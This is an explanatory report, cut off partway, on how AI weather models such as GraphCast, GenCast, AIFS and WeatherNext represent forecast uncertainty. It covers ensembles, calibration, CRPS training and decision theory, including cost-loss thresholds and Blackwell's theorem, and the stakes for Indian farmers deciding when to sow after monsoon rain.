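# Communicating forecast uncertainty when machine-learning weather models guide farmers' decisions

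## From weather model to farm decision: the background

Farmers now use forecasts from machine-learning weather models to decide when to sow, what to plant and how much to spend. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent such forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers. Because every forecast is uncertain, someone has to estimate the uncertainty and put it into words, and farmers have to interpret those words before buying seed. This matters most where a year's income depends on one rainy season. Most of India's 120 million farmers depend on the monsoon for a good harvest, according to ABC News' *Climate change makes India's monsoons erratic*.

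### Sowing after the first rain

In mid-June 2017, after decent early showers, Ambadas Kakade, 83, had to decide whether to sow his ten acres in Marathwada, a dry region of central India. He planted cotton, soybean and two kinds of pulses, and then it did not rain until mid-August, according to *Marathwada's risky second sowing*, from the People's Archive of Rural India. The soybean and pulses shrivelled. At the end of July he pulled out one acre of cotton, on which he had spent 15,000 rupees, and spent another 15,000 on cabbage, which needs less water. He already owed 300,000 rupees to a bank and 500,000 to private lenders. Suresh Chole, elsewhere in Marathwada, had put 45,000 rupees into four and a half acres and expected to recover less than a tenth of it.

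If Kakade had waited, he would have kept his seed, but sowing late also reduces yield. In *Dry Matter Partitioning and Yield of Different Varieties of Soybean* (2017), Neenu, Ramesh and colleagues report sowing ten soybean varieties at Bhopal on 2 July 2011 and again on 17 July, without irrigation. The later sowing cut the average seed yield from 2.67 grams per plant to 0.89. The variety that yielded most when sown early lost 86% of its yield, and the least affected lost about half. These results come from one site in one season, and the paper cites an older estimate of 17–39% for the loss from late sowing.

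District-wide records show much smaller losses. *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) compares yields across India from 1997 to 2022 and finds that a monsoon three weeks late lowered cotton yields by 5.2–8.6% and rice yields by 2–3.4%, even after controlling for the season's total rain. The losses are probably smaller partly because district averages include irrigated fields and farmers who switched crops, and because late rain does not always mean late sowing. A farmer with wet soil in June has to weigh a fairly predictable loss of some yield from waiting against a chance of losing the whole outlay by sowing too early.

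Farmers have rules for when to sow. One that NDTV reported from Beed district is to wait for at least 75 mm of rain; farmers there had sown cotton after two days of showers that brought barely 55 mm. In 2026, farmers faced the same risk on a larger scale. The monsoon reached Kerala, at India's southern tip, on 4 June and then almost stopped, Rural Voice reported in *Monsoon Loses Momentum Amid El Niño Concerns*. Maharashtra received 27.4 mm in the first half of June against a normal 103.8 mm, and its government told farmers not to rush, according to News On AIR's *Maharashtra govt advises farmers to delay sowing amid rainfall deficit* (2026). When rain came later, farmers in one part of Buldhana district sowed about 35,800 hectares. By 14 July, after seven dry days, their seedlings were scorching and many feared having to sow again, the Marathi newspaper Pudhari (2026) reported.

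Farmers at Khetia in Madhya Pradesh sowed soybean, corn and cotton relying on a Meteorological Department forecast, and the seed died or rotted in dry ground, according to the Free Press Journal's *Monsoon Delay Rots Kharif Seeds, Farmers Face Heavy Losses* (2026). The newspaper did not print the forecast, so it is unclear from the article which model produced it, or whether the farmers were given a date, a likelihood or only word that the rains were coming.

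### Why a forecast is a range

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current temperature, wind, pressure and moisture at every height around the globe. Stations, balloons and satellites measure these only in part and with small errors. The errors grow as the forecast runs forward, because slight differences in the air today can put a storm in a quite different place next week. Two forecasts that start from equally plausible estimates may disagree about whether Parbhani gets rain, and nobody can know beforehand which is right. The model also adds errors of its own. A forecaster can therefore defend only a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability.

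Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble, whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is. The raw probability of an event is the fraction of runs in which it happens. If the rains arrive next week in 9 runs out of 30, the raw chance is 30%. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) computed raw probabilities this way in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*. A forecast that includes such chances is called probabilistic, while a deterministic forecast gives one outcome, such as rain on the 14th, with no measure of uncertainty.

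Forecast probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the event happens, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. They are overconfident when they are more extreme than the observed frequencies justify. Telling the difference takes a long record, so a farmer who hears of a 30% chance of a dry spell, sows, and loses the seed has not necessarily had a bad forecast.

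Forecasts become more uncertain as lead time, the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes, increases. Two or three weeks ahead, models have little skill at predicting rain on a particular day or from a particular storm. The start of the monsoon is easier to predict that far ahead because it is a continent-wide shift from a dry regime to a wet one. Masiwal and colleagues found that some ensembles could predict it usefully about 20 days ahead.

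Monsoon onset here means the local start of continuous seasonal rain, the usual signal for sowing. Much of the research on Indian farming uses Moron and Robertson's definition. Onset is the first wet day (at least 1 mm) of the first five-day wet spell after 1 April that brings as much rain as a typical five-day wet spell at that place, provided that no ten-day dry spell, with less than 5 mm in total, follows within 30 days. An early wet spell followed by such a dry spell is a false onset, and the dry weeks can kill seedlings. To announce a true onset five days ahead, a forecaster needs to know the rainfall for roughly the next 35 days, which is at the edge of what any model can predict. For the same reason, a farmer whose field is already wet can't tell whether the onset is true. The onset date in Kerala is little help, since Burlig and colleagues point out that it has virtually no correlation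 with local onset in the rest of India.

Climatology, a forecast made only from the historical record for a place and date, is useful, and researchers usually use it as the baseline for judging a model. In Telangana, the southern Indian state where Burlig and colleagues worked, the rains arrive in early to mid June on average, but the standard deviation of the date is about 20 days, so the average alone is a poor guide to any one year.

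The baseline also needs updating as the season goes on. For an area near 18°N, the record gives a 9% chance that onset falls in the week after 26 June, but a farmer still waiting on that date knows that the rains have not yet come. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, which raises the chance to 42%. The two figures imply that only about 21% of the record's probability lies after 26 June, and the 9% is 42% of that remainder. A model that outperforms the 9% baseline but not the 42% one gives the farmer no new information, and may leave a farmer who trusts it worse informed than before.

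### AI weather models and physics-based models

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations for motion, heat and moisture in each cell on a supercomputer. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on past weather records to predict the next state of the atmosphere, often six hours ahead. Each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, until the forecast reaches days or weeks ahead. GraphCast and GenCast, both from Google DeepMind, work this way, as does AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. NeuralGCM, from Google, is a hybrid that uses physics equations for the large-scale flow and a neural network for processes too small for the grid.

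Learning from the records takes heavy computing, but it happens once, and the model then needs little computing to run. Physics-based forecasting may need hundreds of millions of dollars of infrastructure, whereas some AI models run on a desktop computer, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), a report from a secretariat at the University of Chicago. The difference matters most to countries that could never afford physics-based forecasting. Masiwal and colleagues cite evidence that one-day-ahead forecasts in some low-income countries have been worse than seven-day-ahead forecasts in rich ones. Many AI models are free to download, so a national weather service can produce its own ensemble. It can also run a model over decades of past seasons and compare the results with its own rain-gauge records, as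 Masiwal and colleagues did for India back to 1965.

GenCast needs roughly a hundred times as much computing as the other AI models in that comparison, which is partly why the researchers left it out of the Indian service. Even a country that uses a model needing less computing still relies on the big weather centres, because each forecast needs a fresh estimate of the current atmosphere. India's 2025 forecasts started from estimates that the American and European centres had made.

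### Five steps, and who acts at each

A weather model produces a forecast, which is statistically corrected and then worded as a message. The farmer interprets the message and makes a decision. Information about the forecast's uncertainty can be lost at any of these steps.

The laboratories that build the models and whoever runs them are responsible for the output. GraphCast and the version of AIFS that the Indian project used are deterministic, so a single run gives no estimate of uncertainty. Ensembles do give one, but Masiwal and colleagues found that every ensemble model they tested, including the physics-based one, was overconfident about monsoon onset.

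A weather service or university group usually corrects the model's forecasts. Aitken and colleagues blended NeuralGCM and AIFS forecasts with 124 years of Indian rain-gauge records and adjusted the probabilities to fit what had happened in past years. The blend gave a predicted wet spell more weight on dates when early rain usually lasts and less on dates when it usually stops. The raw NeuralGCM probabilities were overconfident and the blended ones were well calibrated, so a service that skips this step passes on the overconfidence. The corrected forecast is still coarse, because it gives one probability per week for a square more than 200 km on a side, and the rains do not start on the same day throughout such a square.

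Somebody then has to write the message, typically a ministry, a company or a non-profit such as Precision Development, which advised on the Indian programme. A text message has little room, so it is tempting to turn a probability into a plain statement, such as "true onset is not expected in the next 2 weeks", an example from Aitken and colleagues. But families differ in how much risk they can take. A family that a failed crop would ruin may find a 30% chance of a false onset too much to risk, while a family with a secure wage from outside farming may gladly plant. The plain statement serves both badly because it leaves out the probability. The same researchers add that people can use probabilities but that understanding varies with the phrasing, so the wording needs testing on farmers.

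Bad timing can make a message as useless as bad wording can. In Village Square's *Farmers in Maharashtra fear loss of kharif harvest, blame Met department*, a farmer in Latur district said the chief minister's advice on sowing was meaningless because almost 85% of the sowing was already complete.

Farmers interpret forecasts themselves, often with their neighbours. When Burlig and colleagues surveyed farmers in Telangana just before planting, 63.3% named other farmers in their village as a source of information about the coming season, and only 7.4% named the government. A probability passed on in conversation may well be reduced to a yes or a no. Farmers' expectations also differ within villages. After the researchers removed the differences between villages, 46% of the variation in expected monsoon onset dates remained, so the same forecast can be good news for one farmer and bad news for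 a neighbour.

Farmers make the decision, but lenders and insurers shape it, and a farmer who fully understands a 30% chance in a forecast may have no means of acting on it. In 2025 Balkrishna Saravde of Beed district planned to sow soon after heavy early rain, despite official advice to wait, because he had drip irrigation to fall back on, according to Vikaspedia's *Early monsoon in Maharashtra*. Ganesh Bhalekar, a tenant farmer whom the People's Archive of Rural India interviewed in 2017, could not get a bank loan because he owned no land. He already owed a moneylender close to 100,000 rupees and ruled out a second sowing. Only 0.75% of the Telangana farmers had heard of rainfall insurance, and the national crop insurance scheme had stopped operating in the state for lack of demand.

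### Where the evidence comes from

Different kinds of research cover different parts of this chain. Decision theory is used to calculate what a probability is worth to someone with a given amount to lose. Tests against past weather evaluate the model's output and its correction but don't involve farmers. Laboratory and survey experiments examine how people interpret a message, usually with nothing at stake, while randomized field trials measure what farmers did. Deployed services show what organisations send and to how many people. Case reports of wrong forecasts start with the loss and work backwards, often without the original message, as at Khetia. Laws, licences and insurance contracts determine who pays for losses.

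Few studies follow an AI forecast through all five steps. Aitken and colleagues go from the models through the correction to message design, and judge the result by its accuracy. Burlig and colleagues follow a forecast through to farmers' beliefs, spending and food consumption, but that forecast came from a Potsdam Institute statistical method that looks for early signs of the monsoon in climate data, not from an AI weather model. Much of what researchers know about farmers' responses also comes from forecasts made without AI. Whether it applies to AI forecasts depends on how similar the two kinds of forecast are in accuracy and lead time, and on how the messages express uncertainty.

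## How GraphCast, GenCast and later models express uncertainty

An AI weather model's usefulness for giving farmers the odds depends on how its makers trained it. Engineers run the model on past dates, score each prediction against the weather that followed, and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve the score. Their choice of score largely determines the kind of forecast the model produces. GraphCast's score favoured a single best guess for each place and hour. Google DeepMind and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) have since moved to training methods that produce many different forecasts.

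### Why GraphCast's forecasts blur

GraphCast uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours from now. Repeating this step forty times, with each prediction fed into the next, gives a ten-day forecast. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained the model on records from 1979 to 2017 to minimise the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and recorded values.

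Suppose that, given everything anyone can know today, a field has a 75% chance of no rain next Tuesday and a 25% chance of 40 mm. A forecast of 0 mm has an expected squared error of 400 (0.25 × 40²), and a forecast of 40 mm has one of 1,200. A forecast of 10 mm has the lowest possible expected squared error, 300, although neither outcome is 10 mm. The 10 mm is the mean of the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances. The mean minimises expected squared error for any set of outcomes, because that error equals the variance of the outcomes plus the squared distance between the forecast and their mean. Training to minimise squared error cannot reduce the variance, so it pushes the forecast towards the mean.

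Averaging the possible outcomes does little harm six hours ahead, because they barely differ and their average looks like real weather. By day five, a storm could be over any of several districts, and the average is a wide patch of light rain. Sharp forecasts also suffer what meteorologists call the double penalty. A model that puts a storm 100 km from the right place is penalized once for forecasting rain where none fell and again for missing the rain that did fall. A smooth patch of light rain is penalized less for both errors.

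Lam and colleagues first trained GraphCast on single six-hour steps, then gradually lengthened the sequence to twelve steps, or three days. When they later smoothed the finished forecasts, the error generally fell further only beyond the lead time covered in training. GraphCast therefore blurs its forecasts about as much as minimizing squared error requires for the first three days, and less than that afterwards. Its ten-day map is somewhere between one possible state of the weather and a true average of the possible states, and a user can't tell how close it is to either.

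GraphCast performs well even after accounting for blurring. On weather from 2018, it beat HRES, ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast, on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. After the researchers blurred both models' forecasts by the best amount for each, GraphCast still did better on 88.0%. They excluded rainfall from these comparisons because it has known biases in ERA5, the ECMWF reconstruction of past weather that they used for training and testing. The results therefore cover temperature, wind, pressure and humidity, but not the rain forecasts a farmer needs when deciding when to sow.

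Averaging is especially bad at showing the dry spells that kill seedlings. Suppose each of ten days has a 10% chance of 20 mm of rain and is otherwise dry. The average forecast is 2 mm every day, which the onset definition in the previous section counts as ten wet days in a row, totalling 20 mm, with no dry spell. But if the days are independent, there is a 35% chance that all ten stay dry, and the true chance would be higher because dry days tend to cluster. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) measured a similar distortion in wind. Winds from different directions partly cancel when averaged, so the speeds calculated from GraphCast's output were much too low.

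GraphCast does not give a probability. It can forecast 10 mm of rain when 10 mm is nearly certain or when there is a one-in-four chance of 40 mm. Lam and colleagues, who developed GraphCast, called its handling of uncertainty a key limitation.

### Running GraphCast from many starting points

One remedy is to build an ensemble by slightly varying the starting conditions, as physics-based forecasters do. GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute, so fifty runs are practical. Price and colleagues built such an ensemble, GraphCast-Perturbed, to compare with their own model. They started with the small variations that ECMWF supplies to represent uncertainty about the current weather, but these did not spread the forecasts enough, so the team had to add further random variations.

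The GraphCast-Perturbed ensemble was still overconfident on both of the usual checks. The first is the spread-skill ratio, which divides the typical distance of the members from their mean by the typical error of that mean. A ratio of 1 means the spread is about right, and GraphCast-Perturbed fell below 1. The second is the rank histogram, which shows where the actual value falls when the members are sorted from lowest to highest. If the members are realistic, the actual value falls in every position equally often, but with GraphCast-Perturbed it fell too often near or beyond the ends. The ensemble beat ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on only 27% of targets, mostly at short lead times.

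Running GraphCast from different starting points accounts only for errors in the estimate of today's weather. Each forecast still tends towards an average, so fifty forecasts resemble each other more than fifty possible weather outcomes would. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes the same lack of spread in ensembles that combine several models trained on squared error. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble avoids part of the problem by also making random changes to the model as it runs.

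### How GenCast draws many forecasts

GenCast is a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. In training, the network learns to remove random noise added to a recorded state of the atmosphere, given the two states that came before. To make a forecast, it starts with pure noise and refines it in repeated passes into a detailed prediction of how the weather will change over the next 12 hours. That result is the input for the next 12 hours, and thirty such steps make a 15-day forecast. Each step starts from new noise, so a second run from the same weather gives a different and equally plausible forecast.

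GenCast's forecasts don't blur, even though the model is trained to remove noise by minimising squared error. The first pass starts from pure noise and gives something close to an average. But that result already leans slightly towards one outcome, such as a storm over one district, and the next pass narrows the range to outcomes that fit. This continues until one outcome is left, which is determined by the starting noise.

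Price and colleagues illustrated this with Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. Even 15 days ahead, single GenCast forecasts were as sharp as the real weather, while the mean of fifty was blurry, like GraphCast's forecast. The predicted tracks varied widely seven days before landfall and had nearly converged by the last day, so a user could see from their spread how uncertain the typhoon's path still was.

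In tests on 2019 weather, GenCast outperformed ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets, and its spread was usually about the right size. The headline results again exclude rainfall because the researchers did not trust the rain data in ERA5. GenCast's repeated passes also make it slow for an AI model, with one 15-day forecast taking about eight minutes on a specialised chip.

### Scoring a whole ensemble at once

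Other groups kept the single pass and changed the score. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares a whole ensemble with what happened:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the observed value, X and X′ are members picked at random from the ensemble, and E is the average over all such picks. The first term is the members' average distance from y. The second subtracts half their average distance from each other, so spread among the members lowers the score. Lower scores are better. A single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is the size of its error.

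Suppose four ensemble members predict 0, 0, 0 and 40 mm of rain, and none falls. Their average error is 10 mm. Of the 16 ordered pairs of members, including each member paired with itself, six pair a dry member with the wet one, a difference of 40 mm. The average difference across all pairs is 240 ÷ 16 = 15 mm. The ensemble's score is its average error minus half that difference, 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, and lower is better. A single forecast of the average, 10 mm, scores 10. If 40 mm falls instead, the ensemble scores 22.5 and the average forecast 30. The average forecast scores better only if between 5 and 25 mm falls, which no member predicted.

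The score also rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose 40 mm of rain falls on a quarter of such days and none on the rest. An ensemble of 0, 0, 0 and 40 then averages 7.5, which is better than the 10 averaged by four dry members or by two dry and two wet. The best average comes from an ensemble whose share of wet members matches the share of wet days. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. If the formula had only its first term, four dry members would score best, and training would remove the ensemble's spread.

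Training with large ensembles takes a lot of computation, so engineers use two or four members at a time. The ordinary CRPS underestimates the spread of such small ensembles because it counts each member paired with itself, always a difference of zero. The "fair" CRPS leaves those pairs out. In the example, the average difference between members becomes 240 ÷ 12 = 20, half of that is 10, and the ensemble scores exactly 0 on the dry day. It would also score 0 if the fourth member had predicted 400 mm, because when all members but one match the outcome, the last can take any value without changing the score. Lang and colleagues at ECMWF fixed this by mixing 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary one. The ensemble then scores 0.125 with the fourth member at 40 mm and 1.25 with it at 400 mm, which is enough for training to correct a stray member.

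### The models trained this way

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reports that the stochastic version of NeuralGCM, a hybrid that keeps some physics equations, had lower CRPS than ENS for almost all variables, heights and lead times, with a spread-skill ratio of about one. Its grid was 1.4 degrees, or roughly 150 km. A later version learned rain from satellite estimates, and its results matter more to farmers. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) compares 50 members of this version with the 50 of ENS on 732 starting times in 2020. NeuralGCM predicted rain better on all 15 forecast days, but ENS remained better for other variables. NeuralGCM's grid squares were also about 300 km across, so one value covers several districts.

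AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's machine-learning ensemble, feeds random numbers into the network at every six-hour step. Lang and colleagues compared 50 members with the physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024. For most variables above the surface, the AI ensemble was 5–20% better. For rain, it was better for about eight days and then worse, probably because its members had become too alike. In the tropics, its spread was notably smaller than the physics-based ensemble's after the first days. Its errors there were smaller too, so some of the reduction in spread was justified, but the spread seems to have been too small for rain in the second week, a lead time at which a farmer waiting to sow would most want to know the odds.

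In weekly forecasts for 2018–2022, the model did better further ahead, beating the physics-based system on many measures two to three weeks out. It was also better at predicting the Madden-Julian oscillation, a slow eastward-moving pattern of tropical wind and rain, and the spread of its forecasts for the oscillation matched their error at all lead times.

Google DeepMind's next design, functional generative networks, is the basis of WeatherNext 2. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) separate two sources of uncertainty. The first is that the model may be wrong because it learned from limited data, so they trained four models independently and drew a quarter of the ensemble from each. The second is that the weather could develop in several ways even if the model were right. To represent this, they feed in 32 random numbers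 that alter the network's calculations identically across the globe, and each new set of numbers gives a new forecast. On 2023 weather, the ensemble scored better than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average, and ran eight times faster. The main results again excluded rain.

CRPS scores each place and time separately, which could be a serious weakness for farm use, because the chance of a ten-day dry spell depends on how the weather on each day is related to the weather on the others. For example, today and tomorrow might each have a 50% chance of rain. If half the members of an ensemble are wet on both days and half are dry on both, the chance of two dry days is 50%. If whether a member is wet tomorrow doesn't depend on whether it is wet today, the chance is 25%. Both ensembles get the same CRPS because their forecasts for each single day are identical.

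Alet and colleagues found that their forecasts were spatially coherent. Their ensemble beat GenCast by about 8% when they scored averages and maximums over areas from 120 to 3,828 km wide. They speculate that because the whole globe shares the same 32 random numbers, the forecast has little room to vary separately in different places, so the easiest way to score well everywhere is to produce coherent weather. Their tests cover areas and storm tracks, but not runs of dry days.

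WeatherNext 3 succeeded it in August 2026. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an ensemble of 64 members, with hourly values on a grid of about 10 km and a new forecast every hour. A model can be overconfident because it learns how much spread it needs from its errors in training, which are smaller than its errors on new weather. To counter this, the researchers switch off random parts of the network. During training, all members of an ensemble have the same parts missing, so the model gains nothing by exploiting differences in what is missing. In operation, each member has different parts missing, which widens the spread.

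The new model also learned from two satellite-based estimates of rainfall. Google reports that its error scores for rain are up to 50% lower than those of physics-based models when measured against one of those estimates, NASA's IMERG. This is the strongest result for rain among Google's models, but the test favours the new model because it trained on IMERG and the physics-based models did not. An independent check against rain gauges in farming districts would better show what a farmer can expect.

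As of late 2026, WeatherNext 3 is in operation, and Rasp and colleagues list ECMWF's AIFS ensemble as another operational AI model. Google keeps GraphCast and GenCast available as WeatherNext 1 Graph and WeatherNext 1 Gen for research and for comparison with newer models.

### From a count of members to "a 25% chance"

The raw chance of an event is the share of members that predict it. One of the four members above predicts more than 10 mm of rain on Tuesday, so the raw chance of that is 25%. For monsoon onset, the forecaster has to check each member's daily rainfall for a wet spell that meets the definition, then count the members in which that spell starts in a given week.

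The number of ensemble members limits how precise these probabilities can be. Four members can give only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If the true probability is 25%, even a 64-member ensemble will typically show between 20% and 30%, and occasionally 15% or 35%, by chance alone. An event with a true probability of 2% will be absent from all 64 members more than a quarter of the time, so a raw probability of zero does not mean the event is impossible.

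The fraction of ensemble members that predict an event is a sound probability only if the real weather behaves like one more member. If the model produces too much light rain, or its members are too alike, the fraction will be wrong however many members there are. Only comparing past forecasts with what happened can reveal this. If the event occurred on just 15 of the 100 occasions when the model gave a 25% chance, the forecast is not calibrated, and 25% from that model means about 15%.

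A good spread-skill ratio does not replace this check, because it's an average, and errors in opposite directions can cancel in a global figure. In the same period, the AIFS ensemble's spread was too wide for some variables outside the tropics and seemed too narrow for tropical rain. The ratios near 1 for GenCast and WeatherNext 2 come mostly from variables other than rain. For monsoon onset, Masiwal and colleagues found that raw probabilities were generally overconfident.

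### What the public products show

In September 2026 Google announced WeatherNext 3 in Search, Gemini, Maps and its cloud services (*Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*). People who request access to the data can get all 64 ensemble members and compute whatever probability a farm decision calls for, such as the chance of 75 mm of rain within a week. Consumer weather apps usually condense an ensemble to one temperature for each hour and a percentage for rain. That percentage normally refers to any measurable rain, so it is little use to a farmer who needs to know whether enough will fall to sow.

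When a product shows one rainfall amount, that amount depends on how its designers summarised the members. For the four members above, the mean is 10 mm and the median is 0 mm. The range, 0 to 40 mm, is accurate but doesn't show that 0 mm is three times as likely as 40 mm. Google's *Benefits and limitations*, a guide for users of the data, notes that many applications rely on the ensemble mean or on the chance of exceeding a threshold. Averaging the members brings back the blur that the makers of GenCast and its successors worked to remove. Showing a single member instead doesn't solve the problem for rain, because single WeatherNext 3 members contain hexagonal patterns in the rain field that come from the model's internal grid.

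India's agriculture ministry took the probability route in 2025, sending farmers corrected onset probabilities, according to Masiwal and colleagues.

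## Decision theory: what a probability is worth to a farmer

Whether India's agriculture ministry was right to send farmers probabilities depends on what a farmer can do with a number like 30%. Meteorologists usually approach this with the cost-loss model, which dates to Ångström's work in 1922 and Murphy's papers of 1966 and 1977. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes the model for a user who can either pay a fixed cost, C, to be safe from bad weather, or do nothing and lose L if it comes.

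### When to act on a probability

When a calibrated forecast gives bad weather a probability q, bad weather occurs on a fraction q of those occasions. A user who always protects pays C each time, while a user who never protects loses L whenever bad weather occurs, an average of qL per occasion. Protecting is therefore cheaper when q is greater than C/L. This ratio is the user's threshold for acting, and it depends only on the user's own costs.

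Suppose early rain has wetted the fields, but it may be a false onset. In this illustration, waiting to sow costs 1,000 rupees an acre in lost yield. Sowing before a false onset costs a dryland farmer 4,000 rupees an acre, but it costs a farmer with irrigation only 2,000, because a pump can keep some of the seedlings alive. Waiting is therefore better for the dryland farmer when the chance of a false onset is above 25%, and for the irrigated farmer when it is above 50%. If the chance is 30%, sowing costs the dryland farmer 1,200 rupees an acre on average, so waiting is better. It costs the irrigated farmer 600, so sowing is better. Telling everyone to wait would leave the irrigated farmer 400 rupees an acre worse off on average, and telling everyone to sow would leave the dryland farmer 200 worse off.

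Errors in the probability also cost money. If the forecast gives 10% when the true rate is 30%, the dryland farmer expects sowing to cost 400 rupees and goes ahead. The real average is 1,200 rupees, 200 more than waiting costs. The irrigated farmer loses nothing from the same error, because 10% and 30% are both below 50%.

The simple model assumes protection costs the same whatever the weather, as gritting a road does. Waiting to sow is different, because a farmer who waits out a false onset loses little. Richardson's general version gives each combination of action and weather its own cost. If waiting costs 1,000 rupees when the rains hold and nothing when they fail, the thresholds for waiting fall to 20% and 33%. The two farmers still choose differently at a 30% chance of failure, but the dryland farmer should now also wait at 22%.

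Many users have much lower thresholds than these. Richardson lists estimates of 3% for drying raisins, 2–5% for orchards and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. A raisin grower should therefore protect the fruit when there is a 4% chance of rain, even though a yes-or-no forecast would almost certainly be for a dry day.

### What a forecast saves

Farmers without a forecast still know roughly how often early rain proves false, and they can always wait or always sow, whichever is cheaper. Richardson compares a forecast with that baseline and with a perfect forecast:

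V = (cost without forecast − cost with forecast) ÷ (cost without forecast − cost with perfect forecast)

A perfect forecast has a value of 1, and one that saves nothing has a value of 0.

Suppose early rain comes in many seasons. A calibrated forecast gives a 10% chance of a false onset in half of those seasons, 30% in a quarter and 70% in the remaining quarter, so early rain proves false 30% of the time. Without a forecast, the dryland farmer always waits and the irrigated farmer always sows. The table shows the average cost in rupees an acre, assuming that waiting always costs 1,000.

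| What the farmer receives | Dryland farmer | Irrigated farmer |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 1,000 | 600 |
| A yes-or-no warning, issued when the chance is above 50% | 750 | 500 |
| A yes-or-no warning, issued when the chance is above 25% | 700 | 600 |
| The probability | 700 | 500 |
| A perfect forecast | 300 | 300 |

Whatever cut-off the forecaster chooses for the warning, one of the farmers does worse than they would with the probability. By Richardson's measure, the probability is worth 43% as much as a perfect forecast to the dryland farmer and 33% as much to the irrigated farmer.

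Richardson found the same pattern in real forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based model. These were five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, outside the tropics, in the winter of 2001–02. A single deterministic forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 about 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but it was worth nothing to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble's probabilities were worth more to every user, if each acted at their own threshold, and they helped a much wider range of users. ECMWF also found that its ensemble was worth more than its single high-resolution forecast at every cost-loss ratio.

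A single accuracy score can hide these differences. For heavy rain, over 20 mm in a day, the ensemble scored only 0.06 on the Brier skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than climatology. The score equals the average value to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and most of them gain little from a forecast of such a rare event. But for users with low ratios, the same forecast had up to about 60% of the value of a perfect one.

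### When a farmer can't rely on the average

So far the farmers have minimised their average cost over many seasons. But a family with one main crop a year may not be able to absorb a loss while it waits for good years to make up for it. Economists represent this with a utility function, which measures how much an outcome matters to a person, not its value in rupees. If a dryland family has 5,000 rupees an acre and its utility is the square root of its money, so that each extra rupee matters less than the last, its threshold for waiting falls from 25% to about 19%.

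Richardson thinks most users are probably risk-averse and therefore have thresholds below their cost-loss ratios. A user can find the threshold without working out utility in money, by asking what odds would make a gamble between the best and worst outcomes as attractive as a guaranteed middling one. A farmer would ask, "At what chance of losing the seed would I rather wait?"

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows that the best warning policy can change substantially when a user wants to avoid a very large total loss. His example is a month of daily forecasts of a hazard, such as a freeze, that strikes on one day in thirty and costs ten times as much as protection. A user who wants to minimise the average loss should accept false alarms on 8% of the days without the hazard. The best rate rises to 23% if the aim is to minimise the risk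 of a very large total loss. A farmer close to ruin should therefore accept many more unnecessary precautions than one who wants to minimise the average loss.

### Blackwell's theorem

A yes-or-no warning could not have beaten the probability from which the forecaster derived it, whatever numbers were in the table. This follows from a theorem by David Blackwell, a statistician at Howard University, about "experiments", his term for any source of signals about an unknown state of the world. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) counts one experiment as more informative than another if people using it can do at least as well in every decision problem. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone could produce the other experiment's signals from the first one's by discarding or scrambling information. He also proved the converse for a world with only two possible states, and *Equivalent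 Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gives a proof that is not limited to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives a short proof of the theorem's easier half. Anyone with the more detailed signal can turn it into the cruder one and then copy whatever a holder of the cruder signal would do, so they can never do worse. The cruder signal can't be turned back into the detailed one. A farmer can shorten "30%" to "false onset not expected", but can't tell from "not expected" alone whether the chance was 10% or 30%.

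The theorem ranks two forecasts only when a forecaster could make one from the other, so it doesn't show that every probabilistic forecast beats every deterministic one. The perfect forecast in the table is a yes-or-no forecast, and it easily beats the probabilities. A good deterministic model may also serve some farmers better than a poor ensemble. But if a forecaster already has calibrated probabilities, the theorem implies that reducing them to a yes or a no can't help any farmer who understands them.

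### The propositions of Aitken and colleagues

Aitken and colleagues apply Blackwell's theorem to a forecaster who wants farmers to be better off but can't see their soil, savings or irrigation, and who can send only a forecast, not individual advice. They call a forecast useful if no farmer is worse off on average for receiving it and at least one is better off. Their first proposition restates the theorem for this setting. Calibrated probabilities leave every farmer at least as well off, on average, as a deterministic message built from them.

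A calibrated forecast can leave farmers worse off if they rely on it and ignore what they already know. Suppose farmers can judge from the date of the rain how likely it is to prove false. In half of all years, the rain comes before a certain date and proves false 50% of the time. In the other years, it comes later and proves false 10% of the time. The dryland farmer waits after early rain, which costs 1,000 rupees an acre, and sows after late rain, which costs 400 on average, so the overall average is 700. Now suppose a service forecasts a 30% chance of false rain every year. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, because rain does prove false 30% of the time, but a farmer who relies on it alone will always wait and pay 1,000 rupees an acre, 300 more than by using the date.

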